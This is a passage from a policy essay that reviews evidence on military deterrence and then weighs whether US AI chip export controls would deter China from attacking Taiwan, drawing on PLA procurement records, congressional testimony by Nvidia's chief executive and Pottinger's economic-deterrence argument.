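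However, this selection effect does not prove that deterrence works. Deterrence can fail often in crises and still work well overall, but a long peace could equally mean that the rival never wanted to attack.

### Attackers who expect a quick win

Some kinds of military strength seem to deter better than others. In *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, Huth (1988) found that defenders in the 58 cases were better at deterring an attacker when they could deny it a quick and decisive battlefield victory.

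In *Conventional Deterrence* (1983), the political scientist John Mearsheimer distinguishes three plans an attacker might have. In a war of attrition, the attacker wears the defender down in a series of battles with heavy losses. In a blitzkrieg, it breaks through with fast armoured forces and paralyses the defender before the main battles. In a limited-aims attack, it seizes some territory by surprise and then digs in. Leaders rarely choose attrition, because the losses are high and the outcome is uncertain. They are most likely to attack when they think they have found a way to win fast.

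Germany's attack on France is Mearsheimer's best example. Hitler wanted to attack in the autumn of 1939, but his generals objected that their plan would push the Allies back through Belgium and then stall. By February 1940 they had a new plan to send their tanks through the Ardennes forest and cut off the Allied armies in the north. Germany attacked in May, and France fell in six weeks. The Allies had at least as many tanks as Germany. The change since the autumn was that the Germans had a plan they believed would work quickly.

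An attacker with limited aims is harder to deter than one seeking outright conquest. In 1973 Egypt could not defeat Israel outright, so it set out to cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of the far bank under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and bargain from there. Such a plan depends more on surprise than on military superiority. China would be following a similar plan if it seized one of Taiwan's small outlying islands.

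In principle, a defender should ask whether each preparation would spoil the attacker's plan for a quick win. Extra strength that would matter only in the third year of a war may deter very little if the attacker expects to win in a month.

The statistical support for any particular factor in deterrence is weaker. Signorino and Tarar (2006) built the attacker's and defender's calculations into their statistical model, and many of their results contradicted Huth's. They found that the balance of forces, nuclear weapons, alliances, arms transfers, trade and the types of government involved all affected decisions. Many of these factors could help deterrence up to a point and hurt it beyond that. Huth, Gelpi and Bennett found stronger support for deterrence theory in general. In 97 deterrence encounters between great powers from 1816 to 1984, hypotheses drawn from the theory explained escalation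 well, but hypotheses about the structure of the international system did not.

The case studies in *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr and colleagues, 2018), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, suggest that an attacker's motives often matter more than the local balance of forces. A state that sees its position becoming intolerable may attack even when the odds are poor, so the study recommends that defenders make peace more attractive as well as making war look worse.

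### Arms races and war

In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) found that 82% of serious disputes between major powers in an arms race became wars, against 4% of other serious disputes. He identified arms races by fitting curves to each power's military spending to see how fast it was growing before a dispute, then combining the figures for each pair of rivals into an index. If preparation reliably prevented war, disputes between states that were arming against each other should have ended peacefully more often than the rest.

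Diehl (1983), in his own *Arms Races and Escalation*, objected that Wallace's index combined the figures in a way that could count a pair as racing when only one side was arming. He also objected to the coding, which split the two world wars into many separate pairs of enemies, so that a few huge events supplied most of the evidence. When Diehl used his own measure and a stricter list of disputes, the gap nearly disappeared. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tested several measures of arms races on several lists of disputes.

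| Study | Became war, states in an arms race | Became war, other states |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, using Diehl's measure on a larger list | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

The 257 disputes in Sample's row produced 31 wars. If arms races made no difference, about 6 of the 53 disputes between racing states would have become wars, but 14 did. Chance would produce a gap that large about three times in ten thousand. Diehl had so few cases that his gap could easily have been luck. Sample found a positive link between arms races and war with every combination of measure and list, and removing the disputed world war pairs changed the results little. Many of the races that Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful involved states that were at war with each other within five years.

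Still, nearly three-quarters of the disputes between racing states in Sample's data did not become wars. The link also might not be causal, since hostility could lead states both to race and to fight. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether arms races cause war directly, cause it indirectly, or merely accompany it.

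Sample has since defended the view that military build-ups help cause war. Sample (1998), in *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik*, argues that leaders steeped in power politics read a dispute differently when both sides are arming, and make choices that bring war closer. Sample (2016), in *Anticipating War?*, addresses the objection that states arm because they already expect to fight. She argues that they do expect it, at least in conflicts over territory, but only late, after relations have deteriorated. By then, earlier build-ups may have helped cause the deterioration. This fits the "steps to war" account in Senese and Vasquez (2005), *Assessing the Steps to War*. They expect a territorial dispute to become more dangerous as the rivals add alliances, repeated confrontations and military build-ups, all of which are present in the territorial dispute over Taiwan.

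The evidence on arms races is limited for rivals as powerful as the United States and China. *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002) found that mutual build-ups raised the chance of escalation in disputes between two major states and between two minor ones, but not in disputes between a major state and a minor one. The pattern among major states disappeared after 1945. Nuclear weapons are one plausible reason, but major powers have fought each other so rarely since then that there is little data.

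A more recent study, Benmelech and Monteiro's *Military Spending and War* (2025), offers modest support for preparedness. It compared defence budgets with armed conflicts across many countries over 75 years. Contrary to what the spiral model would suggest, increases in spending did not raise the risk of conflict in the short run, and they brought a small but lasting decline in the long run. They also made the wars that occurred bloodier. These findings do not contradict Sample, because one state's budget can rise without a rival matching it. But they do not support the expectation that a build-up will prevent a war in the next few years.

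### Alliances and troops abroad

Alliances are another way of preparing, and they raise the same problem of cause and effect. In a 2003 article, the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds examined what treaties promised, using data from 1816 to 1944. A state was less likely to become a target if its allies had promised to defend it. A potential attacker was more likely to start a dispute if others had promised to help it attack or to stay neutral. Leeds and Jesse Johnson later extended the period to 2001 and found that defence pacts made states less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others, according to *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011). The pacts therefore did not seem to make allies reckless.

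In *Do Alliances Really Deter* (2015), Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers came to nearly the opposite conclusion with a different design. They used ten-year windows and compared conflict before and after the fifth year, when some of the states formed an alliance. According to Chicago Policy Review's summary, *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?*, new alliances were associated with more disputes and more wars before 1945. In the nuclear era, they were associated with fewer disputes but no fewer wars.

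An obvious weakness of the before-and-after comparison is that states look for allies when they feel threatened, and the years after they find them might have been worse without them. Kenwick and his co-authors tried to allow for this but accept that they did not fully solve the problem and cannot claim to have shown causation. In their reply, *Theory, data, and deterrence*, Leeds and Johnson showed that their own result held under many of the research design changes the critics had proposed.

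James Morrow then re-analysed both sides' data. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* suggests that alliances provoke only when the opposing states have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter when they do. This may be because an old enemy learns little new about hostility from a pact, whereas the pact may alarm a state that had not thought of itself as an enemy. China and the United States are closer to old enemies than to states with no such history.

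Whether defence alliances prevent or provoke conflict is still disputed. The course text *Alliances and War* uses a simple test on data from 1816 to 2014 and finds no significant effect in either direction. It suggests the measure may have been too blunt, because it counted every defence treaty, even those that did not apply to the attacker in question. Military coordination between allies in peacetime also seems to matter. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) reports that states in alliances with high military coordination were 23% less likely to be the target of a dispute than states in alliances with low coordination.

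Two more RAND studies examined American forces stationed abroad. *U.S. Presence and the Incidence of Conflict* (O'Mahony and colleagues, 2018) linked American troops to a lower risk of war between states, but also to more threats, shows of force and other low-level disputes. *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (Frederick and colleagues, 2020) found the clearest deterrent effect for heavy ground forces, such as tank units, and little evidence of one for air and naval forces. Perhaps this is because tanks are hard to remove in a crisis, while ships and aircraft can leave quickly. The finding is discouraging for Taiwan, since the United States would defend it mainly from the sea and air.

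### The record of restraint

Researchers have far fewer cases of restraint to count, so the evidence comes from experiments and a handful of episodes. The best-known plan is graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT), which the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). Under GRIT, a government keeps its nuclear weapons throughout. It announces a small conciliatory step, invites the rival to respond in kind, and carries the step out on schedule whatever the rival says. It takes larger steps if the rival reciprocates and responds firmly on any step the rival exploits. If the rival does not reciprocate, the government still keeps taking small steps for a while.

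Svenn Lindskold, another psychologist, tested parts of this in the laboratory in the 1970s and 1980s. Students played versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if both cooperate. They generally cooperated more when their opponent announced cooperative moves and then made them. But the students risked only a few points, while a government that trusts the wrong opponent could lose a war. In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman tracked how the United States, the Soviet Union and China behaved towards one another over the Cold War. They found that the three countries often responded in kind, so friendly acts had some effect.

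The thaw of 1963 came closest to a real trial of Osgood's approach. In a speech on 10 June, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. The Soviet press printed the speech in full, and within days the two governments agreed to set up a crisis hotline. In August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. That autumn Kennedy approved wheat sales to the Soviet Union. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who called the episode "the Kennedy experiment", thought it supported Osgood's approach.

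But the experiment had no control group, and the thaw may have had other causes. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, and Moscow was quarrelling with Beijing. The steps also required little sacrifice, since the United States had recently finished a large series of atmospheric tests and both countries went on testing underground. The thaw lowered tension without stopping the arms race, and by 1970 the Soviet Union had more than a thousand intercontinental missiles. Kennedy also took the first step from a position of clear nuclear superiority.

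In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and maintained the moratorium for about a year and a half while the United States kept testing, but this convinced few people in Washington. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles, and the United States agreed to destroy 846. In December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Andrew Kydd regards steps like the treaty and the troop cuts as the costly signals that finally persuaded the West.

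Supporters of preparedness argue instead that the American military build-up of the early 1980s persuaded Soviet leaders that they could not win the competition. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, two other political scientists, put most weight on Soviet economic decline, which made the old policy too expensive to continue. These explanations can all be partly right. Gorbachev's cuts show that a state can change its rival's mind through restraint if it gives up something that matters. But his example is unlikely to encourage restraint in Beijing, since the Soviet Union lost its allies within a year of the UN speech and ceased to exist two years later.

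### 1914 and 1938

People who fear escalation spirals cite the outbreak of war in 1914, while people who fear weakness cite the Munich agreement of 1938. Each case supports part of the argument it is used to make.

By 1914 every major power in Europe had prepared for war, but the preparations did not keep the peace and in some ways made war more likely. Russia was enlarging its army and building railways towards the German border, with the work due to finish around 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, argued that Germany should fight a preventive war before then. Japanese leaders reasoned similarly in 1941 after the United States cut off their oil.

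Yet Britain also failed to threaten Germany clearly enough in 1914. German leaders thought Britain would probably stay out. When a firm British warning reached Berlin on the night of 29 July, Bethmann Hollweg cabled Vienna twice to urge restraint, but Austria had gone too far to turn back easily and Russia was about to mobilise. Many historians think an earlier warning might have prevented the war, and Fearon considers it plausible. Over-preparation is therefore too simple an explanation for the war, since Germany feared Russia's growing strength but did not fear Britain's enough.

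At Munich, Britain and France agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Hitler occupied Prague less than six months later. The concession deprived Czechoslovakia of its border fortifications and seems to have convinced Hitler that the Western powers would not fight. The episode is strong evidence that concessions do not satisfy a leader who wants far more than his rivals can offer.

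Munich is weaker evidence against restraint, because Britain and France were practicing appeasement. Britain had already been rearming for several years, and one argument for Munich was that it needed more time. What happened next doesn't show that firmness would have worked either. In March 1939 Britain promised to defend Poland, and France backed the promise, but they lacked the local strength that Huth and Russett found so important and could do little to stop a German invasion of a country on Germany's far side. In August Hitler made a pact with Stalin that removed the risk of a major war in the east, and on 1 September he attacked Poland.

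Researchers have disagreed on how to classify Munich. Huth and Russett count it as a failure of deterrence because the defenders made large concessions under threat of force. Lebow and Stein originally classified it as a partial, short-lived success but later changed that to a failure.

The crises of 1914 and 1938 are famous because a world war followed each. Anyone choosing between policies would also need to know how often rivals armed heavily without fighting, and how often a concession settled a quarrel that people have since forgotten. Leaders misjudged their rivals in different ways in 1914 and 1938, but a government today cannot learn from either case which mistake it is making.

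### Preparation, restraint or both

The evidence that military preparation deters attack is strongest when the preparation is specific. A defender can reasonably claim to deter an attack if it has forces in place that can prevent a quick victory and would be hard to withdraw. The case for a general build-up is much weaker, because higher military spending appears to reduce conflict only slightly and slowly, and an arms race with a territorial rival may well make war more likely.

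There is less evidence for restraint than for preparation, and almost all of restraint's successes involve states that stayed heavily armed. Kennedy could safely stop atmospheric nuclear tests, and even Gorbachev kept thousands of warheads. No comparable case shows a weakly defended state holding off a greedy neighbour by restraint alone. The case for restraint is strongest when a secure state adds it to its defences.

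Huth's 58 cases support the same conclusion. The ability to deny a quick victory helped deterrence, and so did reciprocity, which means answering firmness with firmness and conciliation with conciliation. NATO did something like this in 1979, when it decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate limits on such weapons. For years the policy looked like a failure. The missiles began to arrive in 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks, and a NATO exercise that autumn alarmed some officials in Moscow. Four years later the two sides agreed to destroy the whole class of missile. Deploying the missiles gave NATO something to trade, but it also needed a Soviet leader who was willing to trade, and 1983 could have gone much worse.

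None of these studies measures what happens when a state withholds technology from a rival. Western governments did so throughout the Cold War, but the studies counted troops, budgets, treaties and threats. Their best-supported finding is that attackers hold back when they cannot expect to win quickly. This would support chip controls only if less computing power made a quick Chinese victory over Taiwan less likely.

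## The argument that weaker military AI would keep China from attacking

The most direct argument for the controls as deterrence is about the battlefield. If China's forces have worse AI than they could have had, its leaders should expect less success against Taiwan and may decide not to try. This is deterrence by denial, and it rests on five premises:

1. Advanced AI adds materially to military power.
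2. Chips sold to Chinese companies would end up serving the armed forces.
3. The controls leave China with less capable AI than it would otherwise have.
4. A China with weaker AI expects less from an attack.
5. No side effect of the controls outweighs this gain.

All five premises have to be true. If each is 80% likely and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. Premise 3 depends on how well the controls work in practice, and premise 5 depends on how Beijing reacts to them, so each needs separate evidence. The evidence on the other three comes mostly from what the Chinese armed forces buy and what a war over Taiwan would involve.

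### The reasons in the rules

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) tightened the controls in October 2023, it said the purpose was to restrict China's access to technologies it could use "to modernize its military capabilities". The bureau argued that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. It wrote that China wants the chips to help its forces overtake those of America and its allies.

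The Bureau of Industry and Security's remote-access rule of November 2026 has a longer list, which includes weapons, disinformation, the theft of algorithms, and "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption".

The bureau introduces these two rules as a way to deny China military capability, and does not claim that they will deter a war. Its case would hold whatever Chinese leaders intend. If a war comes anyway, the United States and Taiwan would rather face a less capable enemy, and that may be reason enough for the controls. An argument for deterrence must also show that limiting what China's army can do would affect whether its government decides to attack.

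### What the Chinese military wants from AI

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has made AI part of its doctrine. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Chinese military writing describes modernisation in three overlapping phases: mechanisation, the use of information technology, and "intelligentization", which means building AI into how the forces fight.

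The PLA also publishes records of many of its purchases. In records from 2020, CSET found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment in a sample of more than 66,000. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reviews thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for AI in every domain of warfare, including software to merge data from many sensors and "decision support" systems that help commanders choose targets. The Decoder, reporting on an article by the same three researchers, also lists unmanned combat vehicles, ship tracking, drone swarms and tools for making deepfakes.

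More recently, the PLA has turned to large language models from civilian developers. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published in April 2026, describes requests to deploy models trained by leading Chinese AI companies.

A request for proposals only describes what the PLA wants, and some of these systems will never work. The PLA also keeps its most sensitive projects out of public records. Still, the records are good evidence that it takes AI seriously and is spending money on it in many areas.

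### Which uses need many chips

AI could matter a great deal in war without advanced chips mattering much, because military uses differ enormously in how much compute they need. These are rough orders of magnitude:

| Military use | Compute needed | Likely effect of the chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a drone or missile onto its target | One small chip on board | None |
| Finding ships and launchers in satellite images | From one server to a few thousand chips, depending on the area | Small |
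| Running an existing language model for staff officers | One server for a small group, many for a whole army | Small |
| Simulating hypersonic flight or nuclear explosions | A supercomputer | Moderate |
| Running large numbers of AI agents to break into networks | Hundreds or thousands of chips | Large |
| Training a leading general-purpose model | Tens of thousands of chips for months | Large |

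The chips in the first row are far below the legal limits. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for hobbyists and robot makers that cost $249 in late 2024, has a total processing performance of a few hundred, while the 2023 limit is 4,800. Such a chip can recognise a tank or keep a drone on course when jamming cuts its radio link.

Running a language model takes far less hardware than training one. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 2,048 Nvidia H800s for about eight weeks to train V3, the model on which it built the better-known R1. R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs about 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so a single server with eight of them can hold the whole model and still have memory left for running it. Eight H200s are about 1% of the threshold in the new remote-access rule, and no export control can reliably keep so few chips from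 the armed forces of a country as large as China.

The American experience suggests that some mid-sized military uses of AI can together require many chips. The Pentagon's Project Maven began in 2017 by using AI to analyse drone video. Its existing computers could not do the job, so it had to buy a great many AI chips. Its budget eventually passed $250 million a year, according to *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, by Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank. But at roughly $30,000 a chip, even that whole budget would buy only about 8,000, far fewer than one large AI company now uses.

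Allen points out that AI chips also suit modelling of hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, with less computing power than a modern phone, and paraded a hypersonic missile in 2019, so it does not need the newest chips to build either. But it has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1996 and must rely on simulation for new designs, so faster computers should help it improve its existing weapons.

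The military case for the controls is therefore strongest in the last two rows, cyber operations and the training of leading models. The rows are also connected, because a developer can use a large model to train a small one that runs on cheap hardware. A better large model today may mean a better drone in two years. Premise 1 is true, but much of what the PLA could use against Taiwan needs either few chips or chips that anyone can buy, so the controls affect it only indirectly.

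### From companies to the armed forces

Before October 2022, American companies could sell advanced AI chips to most Chinese buyers but not to known military ones. Allen thinks the companies generally obeyed. The PLA got the chips anyway, because networks of resellers inside China bought them legally and passed them on.

CSIS reports that CSET researchers reviewed 21,088 PLA contracts from April to November 2020 and found that every purchase of AI chips specified an American product. CSIS also cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found China's main nuclear weapons institute had repeatedly bought American chips, even though the United States put it on its export blacklist in 1997.

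These purchases show that the old rules failed, but they were small. *Silicon Twist* (2022), by Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues at the Georgetown centre, found only 97 individual AI chips in the PLA's public purchase records, nearly all of them American designs. Secret purchases may have been much larger. The recorded purchases also date from before the controls, when American chips were the easy choice, so they don't show what the PLA uses now.

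Military–civil fusion, China's policy of getting civilian companies and universities to work for the armed forces, underlies the use of resellers and makes a blacklist hard to write. CSET collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and counted 1,560 different organisations among the winners. Only 338 of them had won more than one contract, so blocking a company after it wins a military contract would usually be too late.

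Chinese universities also work on military AI. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* reports that Shanghai Jiao Tong University won fourteen defence contracts for AI-related systems in two years. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network that links sensors to weapons so that any weapon can fire at a ship found by any sensor. Others covered drone swarms and the tracking of fast-moving targets. A chip sold to such a university for teaching could quickly be switched to work on the kill web.

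The same data also show the limits of fusion. State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing PLA ties still lead the market, making up eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most contracts. Most Chinese technology companies probably do no military work, but Premise 2 requires only that the United States cannot tell in advance which chips will reach the PLA. The record before 2022 supports that well.

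The PLA's easy access to chips also weakens the denial argument for controls. Suppose China would have two million AI chips without the controls and one million with them, and its armed forces want 50,000. Beijing could supply all 50,000 in either case, and the shortage would fall entirely on civilian users because the government puts national defence first. Cole McFaul, one of the researchers behind the contract study, said the range of technologies in the data "speaks to our limited ability to really hammer or constrain China's military modernization", as CSET reports.

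Even at the front of the queue, the PLA cannot get a better model than Chinese companies can train. If DeepSeek and its competitors have too little compute, their models will be worse, and so will the military tools that the PLA builds on them. This is the most convincing form of premise 2. It also means that the United States can weaken the PLA's language models only by holding back Chinese AI in general, including its medical research and office software. The argument therefore ends up justifying pressure on a whole civilian industry, which China is more likely to see as hostile than pressure on military AI alone.

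### Jensen Huang's case for selling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been the best-known opponent of this reasoning. He told CNN (2025) in July 2025 that denying someone technology "is not a goal. It's a tactic", and that the tactic had not served its goal. He wanted the world's AI to run on American technology, much as world trade runs on the dollar. He estimated that half of the world's AI developers are Chinese, and argued that America could not lead if it cut them off. That October he warned that policies that harm China often harm America too, and sometimes harm it more, as Ma (2025) reported.

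The interviewer asked whether Nvidia would strengthen Chinese weapons. Huang replied that there was no need to worry, because the Chinese military "simply can't rely on" American chips that the US government might restrict at any time. He also said that China already had plenty of supercomputers and did not need Nvidia's chips to build up its forces.

His first reply is a reasonable guess about what a cautious general would do, but the 2020 contracts show that the PLA did buy American chips when it had the chance. The PLA also had less to fear than Huang implied, because a later ban stops new deliveries but does not disable chips that a buyer already owns. His second reply is stronger, because China very likely has enough chips already for drones, image recognition, and a small server running a downloaded model. But the reply fails for training leading models, because developers everywhere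 want more compute for that than they can get.

On 1 December 2026, Huang answered questions from members of two House committees for more than eleven hours. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by its Republican majority, reports that he said he was not aware of the Chinese military using Nvidia chips, was not familiar with the military uses of his technology, and would defer to the government on such questions. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* contrasts these answers with his earlier certainty that China was not using American chips to train its weapons.

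Two days later he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee. The senators wanted to know about smuggling and about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips and whose former executive Alice Huang had had an affair with him. In his written testimony, Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, set out three principles:

- The world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology.
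- America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.
- Open models, which anyone can download, are important to America's freedom to innovate.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wrote that he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough until recently, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. Under questioning, he admitted that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China.

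Huang still wanted to sell to China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports his argument that older generations of American chips should compete abroad wherever the government allows it. Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called this "totally unacceptable". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out computing power, possibly to customers with links to the Chinese military. Huang answered that those users were not his customers and that knowing who they were was "a real problem for the world". Allen says something similar about the resellers, and supporters of a countrywide ban could have quoted Huang's answer with approval.

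Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, said she had not met a single American who thought "we should let the Chinese military use America's own AI technology against us", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), the two Republican House chairmen who had questioned Huang accused him of "willful blindness" about national security and called on Congress to pass export legislation before the end of the year. A Justice Department official told *Newsweek* that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

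The hearing damaged Huang's credibility more than his argument. He has an obvious financial interest in selling chips, and he cannot vouch that they are harmless when he does not know how armies use them. But his lack of knowledge is not evidence that the PLA depends on Nvidia, and nobody at the hearing had to show that fewer chips would make China less likely to attack.

*Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes a more careful case for selling chips to China. The foundation agrees that the United States should keep advanced AI out of Chinese military systems, but calls cutting American firms off from the entire Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". It would rather control the machines that make chips, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the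 fish". This would slow China's own chip industry while letting American companies keep their revenue from chip sales. But the foundation offers no way to sell to Chinese companies without also supplying the PLA, and the attempt to separate the two before 2022 failed.

### What a war over Taiwan would turn on

Even if the controls weaken China's military AI, they deter an attack only if that weakness affects the war Chinese leaders have in mind. To invade Taiwan, China would have to disrupt the island's communications and power, destroy its missiles and aircraft, hold off American forces, and then carry an army across the strait and keep it supplied.

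For *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham ran a war game twenty-four times in which China invades Taiwan in 2026. China failed to take the island in most runs, but all sides suffered heavy losses. They concluded that a successful defence depended on four conditions, none of them mainly about AI: Taiwan's troops had to hold, American forces had to join at once, the United States had to be able to use its bases in Japan, and it had to be able to sink the Chinese fleet quickly from long range.

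AI could make the most difference in finding targets. Taiwan's porcupine strategy relies on small mobile launchers that survive the first strikes. In 1991, American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for six weeks without one confirmed kill. Software that searches images from hundreds of satellites within minutes might do much better, and a commander who could find the launchers would have good reason to expect a quick victory. The PLA's requests for data fusion and targeting systems suggest that it wants this capability.

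The defender would be looking for targets too. An invasion fleet in open water is easier to spot than a truck under trees, so if both sides get better at searching, the defender may gain more. Export controls would also do little to stop China from getting better at image recognition, which needs fairly few chips.

Export controls are better suited to limiting cyberattacks on Taiwan's power grid, or on the ports and depots that supply American forces. These attacks depend on the quality of the best available model and on how many copies of it an attacker can run, both of which take a lot of compute. The effect on a war is uncertain, because defenders can also use AI to find and repair the flaws attackers would exploit. A blockade would depend more on ships and patience than on AI.

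Chip controls would also take time to affect what the PLA can do. If China could buy a chip today, it might add it to a cluster next spring and use it to help train a model by the autumn. The PLA would then have to build that model into its systems, test them and teach officers to use them, which could easily take another year or two. In 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi Jinping had told the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. An attack that soon would rely mostly on ships, missiles and software that China already has. Cyber operations are again the exception, since hackers can start using a new model on the day they get it. For most other uses, the controls would mainly affect a war in the 2030s.

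Deterrence depends on what Chinese leaders believe. They seem to think that AI will be central to future wars, which supports premise 4, because leaders who believe that and know they are behind should be cautious. But they may find it hard to know whether they are behind. Analysts can count tanks in satellite images, but nobody can see from outside how well a targeting system will work, and officers have reasons to tell their superiors that it works well. So the PLA might be as confident with second-rate AI as it would be with the best.

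The earlier inequality, in which a government attacks if pV − C is more than S, shows how much a small effect could matter. If the prize V is 100, the cost of war C is 40 and the value of peace S is 10, China attacks if it puts its chance of winning, p, above 0.5. Suppose the controls reduce that chance by 0.03, which is a guess.

| Chance of winning without the controls | Chance with them | Result |
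|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.57 | China attacks either way |
| 0.52 | 0.49 | The controls prevent a war |
| 0.40 | 0.37 | China stays at peace either way |

The controls change China's decision only if it already values attacking and peace about equally. They still deserve consideration, because wars start near that point and nobody knows how far China is from it. In the middle row, the controls cut the value of attacking from 12 to 9, just below the 10 that China expects from peace. If they also lowered the value China places on peace by more than one point, China would still attack.

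## The argument that dependence on foreign chips would keep China from attacking

If China values its access to foreign chips, selling it those chips gives it something to lose by attacking Taiwan. This is the basis of economic deterrence, in which the punishment is lost trade. Its supporters want China to keep buying foreign chips, unlike supporters of the battlefield argument, who want China to go without the best ones.

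### Pottinger's case

Matthew Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in President Trump's first term, gives the fullest version of the argument in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, a chapter published in 2023. He regards military strength as a core part of deterrence, but thinks it is now "necessary but insufficient" because China's forces have improved so much. He wants an economic deterrent as well, and China's reliance on America and its allies for chips offers one.

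Pottinger thinks Xi Jinping would attack Taiwan only if he believed that war would achieve more than peace and that its consequences would be manageable. Xi could be more confident about the consequences if China made its own chips. Pottinger does not expect this to be a primary factor in the decision, but he wants worries about chip supply to add to Xi's doubts.

He calls his policy "constrainment". It mainly aims to stop China from capturing so much of the chip market that it could cut off everyone else, not to stop it from buying chips. He would still keep chips out of China's hypersonic missiles, supercomputers and surveillance systems. He compares the policy to letting China buy oil while preventing it from becoming OPEC, the producers' cartel.

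Pottinger points out that Beijing has already restricted trade with Australia, Norway, South Korea and others to change their policies. In a 2020 speech, Xi called for making foreign supply chains more dependent on China as a "deterrent capability" against countries that might cut off its supplies. Each side therefore wants the other to depend on it. Allies that relied on Chinese chips would also hesitate to punish China over Taiwan, which would make threats against China less believable.

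### Why he targets the machines

Pottinger puts more weight on restricting chipmaking machines than on restricting finished chips, because a country that buys the machines can eventually make its own chips instead of having to keep buying new ones as the old ones become outdated. The October 2022 rules covered equipment for making processors of the 16-nanometre generation or newer. He would extend them to the 28-nanometre generation, which is older but still common in cars, electronics and weapons.

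Pottinger would also restrict the parts that go into the machines. China's largest toolmaker, NAURA, sold $1.2 billion of equipment in 2021, but it and its Chinese competitors relied on American, European and Japanese suppliers for parts such as power supplies and vacuum systems. Without those parts, they would find it much harder to replace foreign machines with their own. He calls this the "jet-engine strategy", presumably because China assembles its own airliners but still buys Western engines for them.

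The strategy would be expensive for American and allied companies, and Pottinger accepts that it could slow progress in chip technology worldwide. It would also fail if Japan or the Netherlands kept selling what the United States withheld. Even with their help, he expects export controls to delay China's access to the technology more than prevent it.

### Withholding chips or threatening to withhold them

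A government cannot threaten to take away chips that it already refuses to sell. In the earlier inequality, pV − C > S, V was 100, C was 40 and S was 10. If access to foreign chips accounts for 15 of S, everything else China expects from peace is worth −5, perhaps because it sees Taiwan drifting away.

If China would lose the chips by attacking, it attacks only when its chance of winning, p, is above 0.5. If the United States cuts off the chips in peacetime, S falls to −5 and China attacks whenever p is above 0.35. Withholding the chips therefore makes war less tempting only if it also lowers China's chance of winning by more than 15 percentage points. The previous section's guess was a reduction of 3 points.

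The 15 is also invented, and two things could make withholding chips look better. If China valued Taiwan at 300 instead of 100, cutting its chance of winning by more than 5 percentage points would be enough, because each point would matter three times as much. The controls also cover only AI chips. If those account for only 3 of the 15, withholding them lowers S by 3, which a cut of 3 percentage points in China's chance of winning would exactly offset with Taiwan valued at 100.

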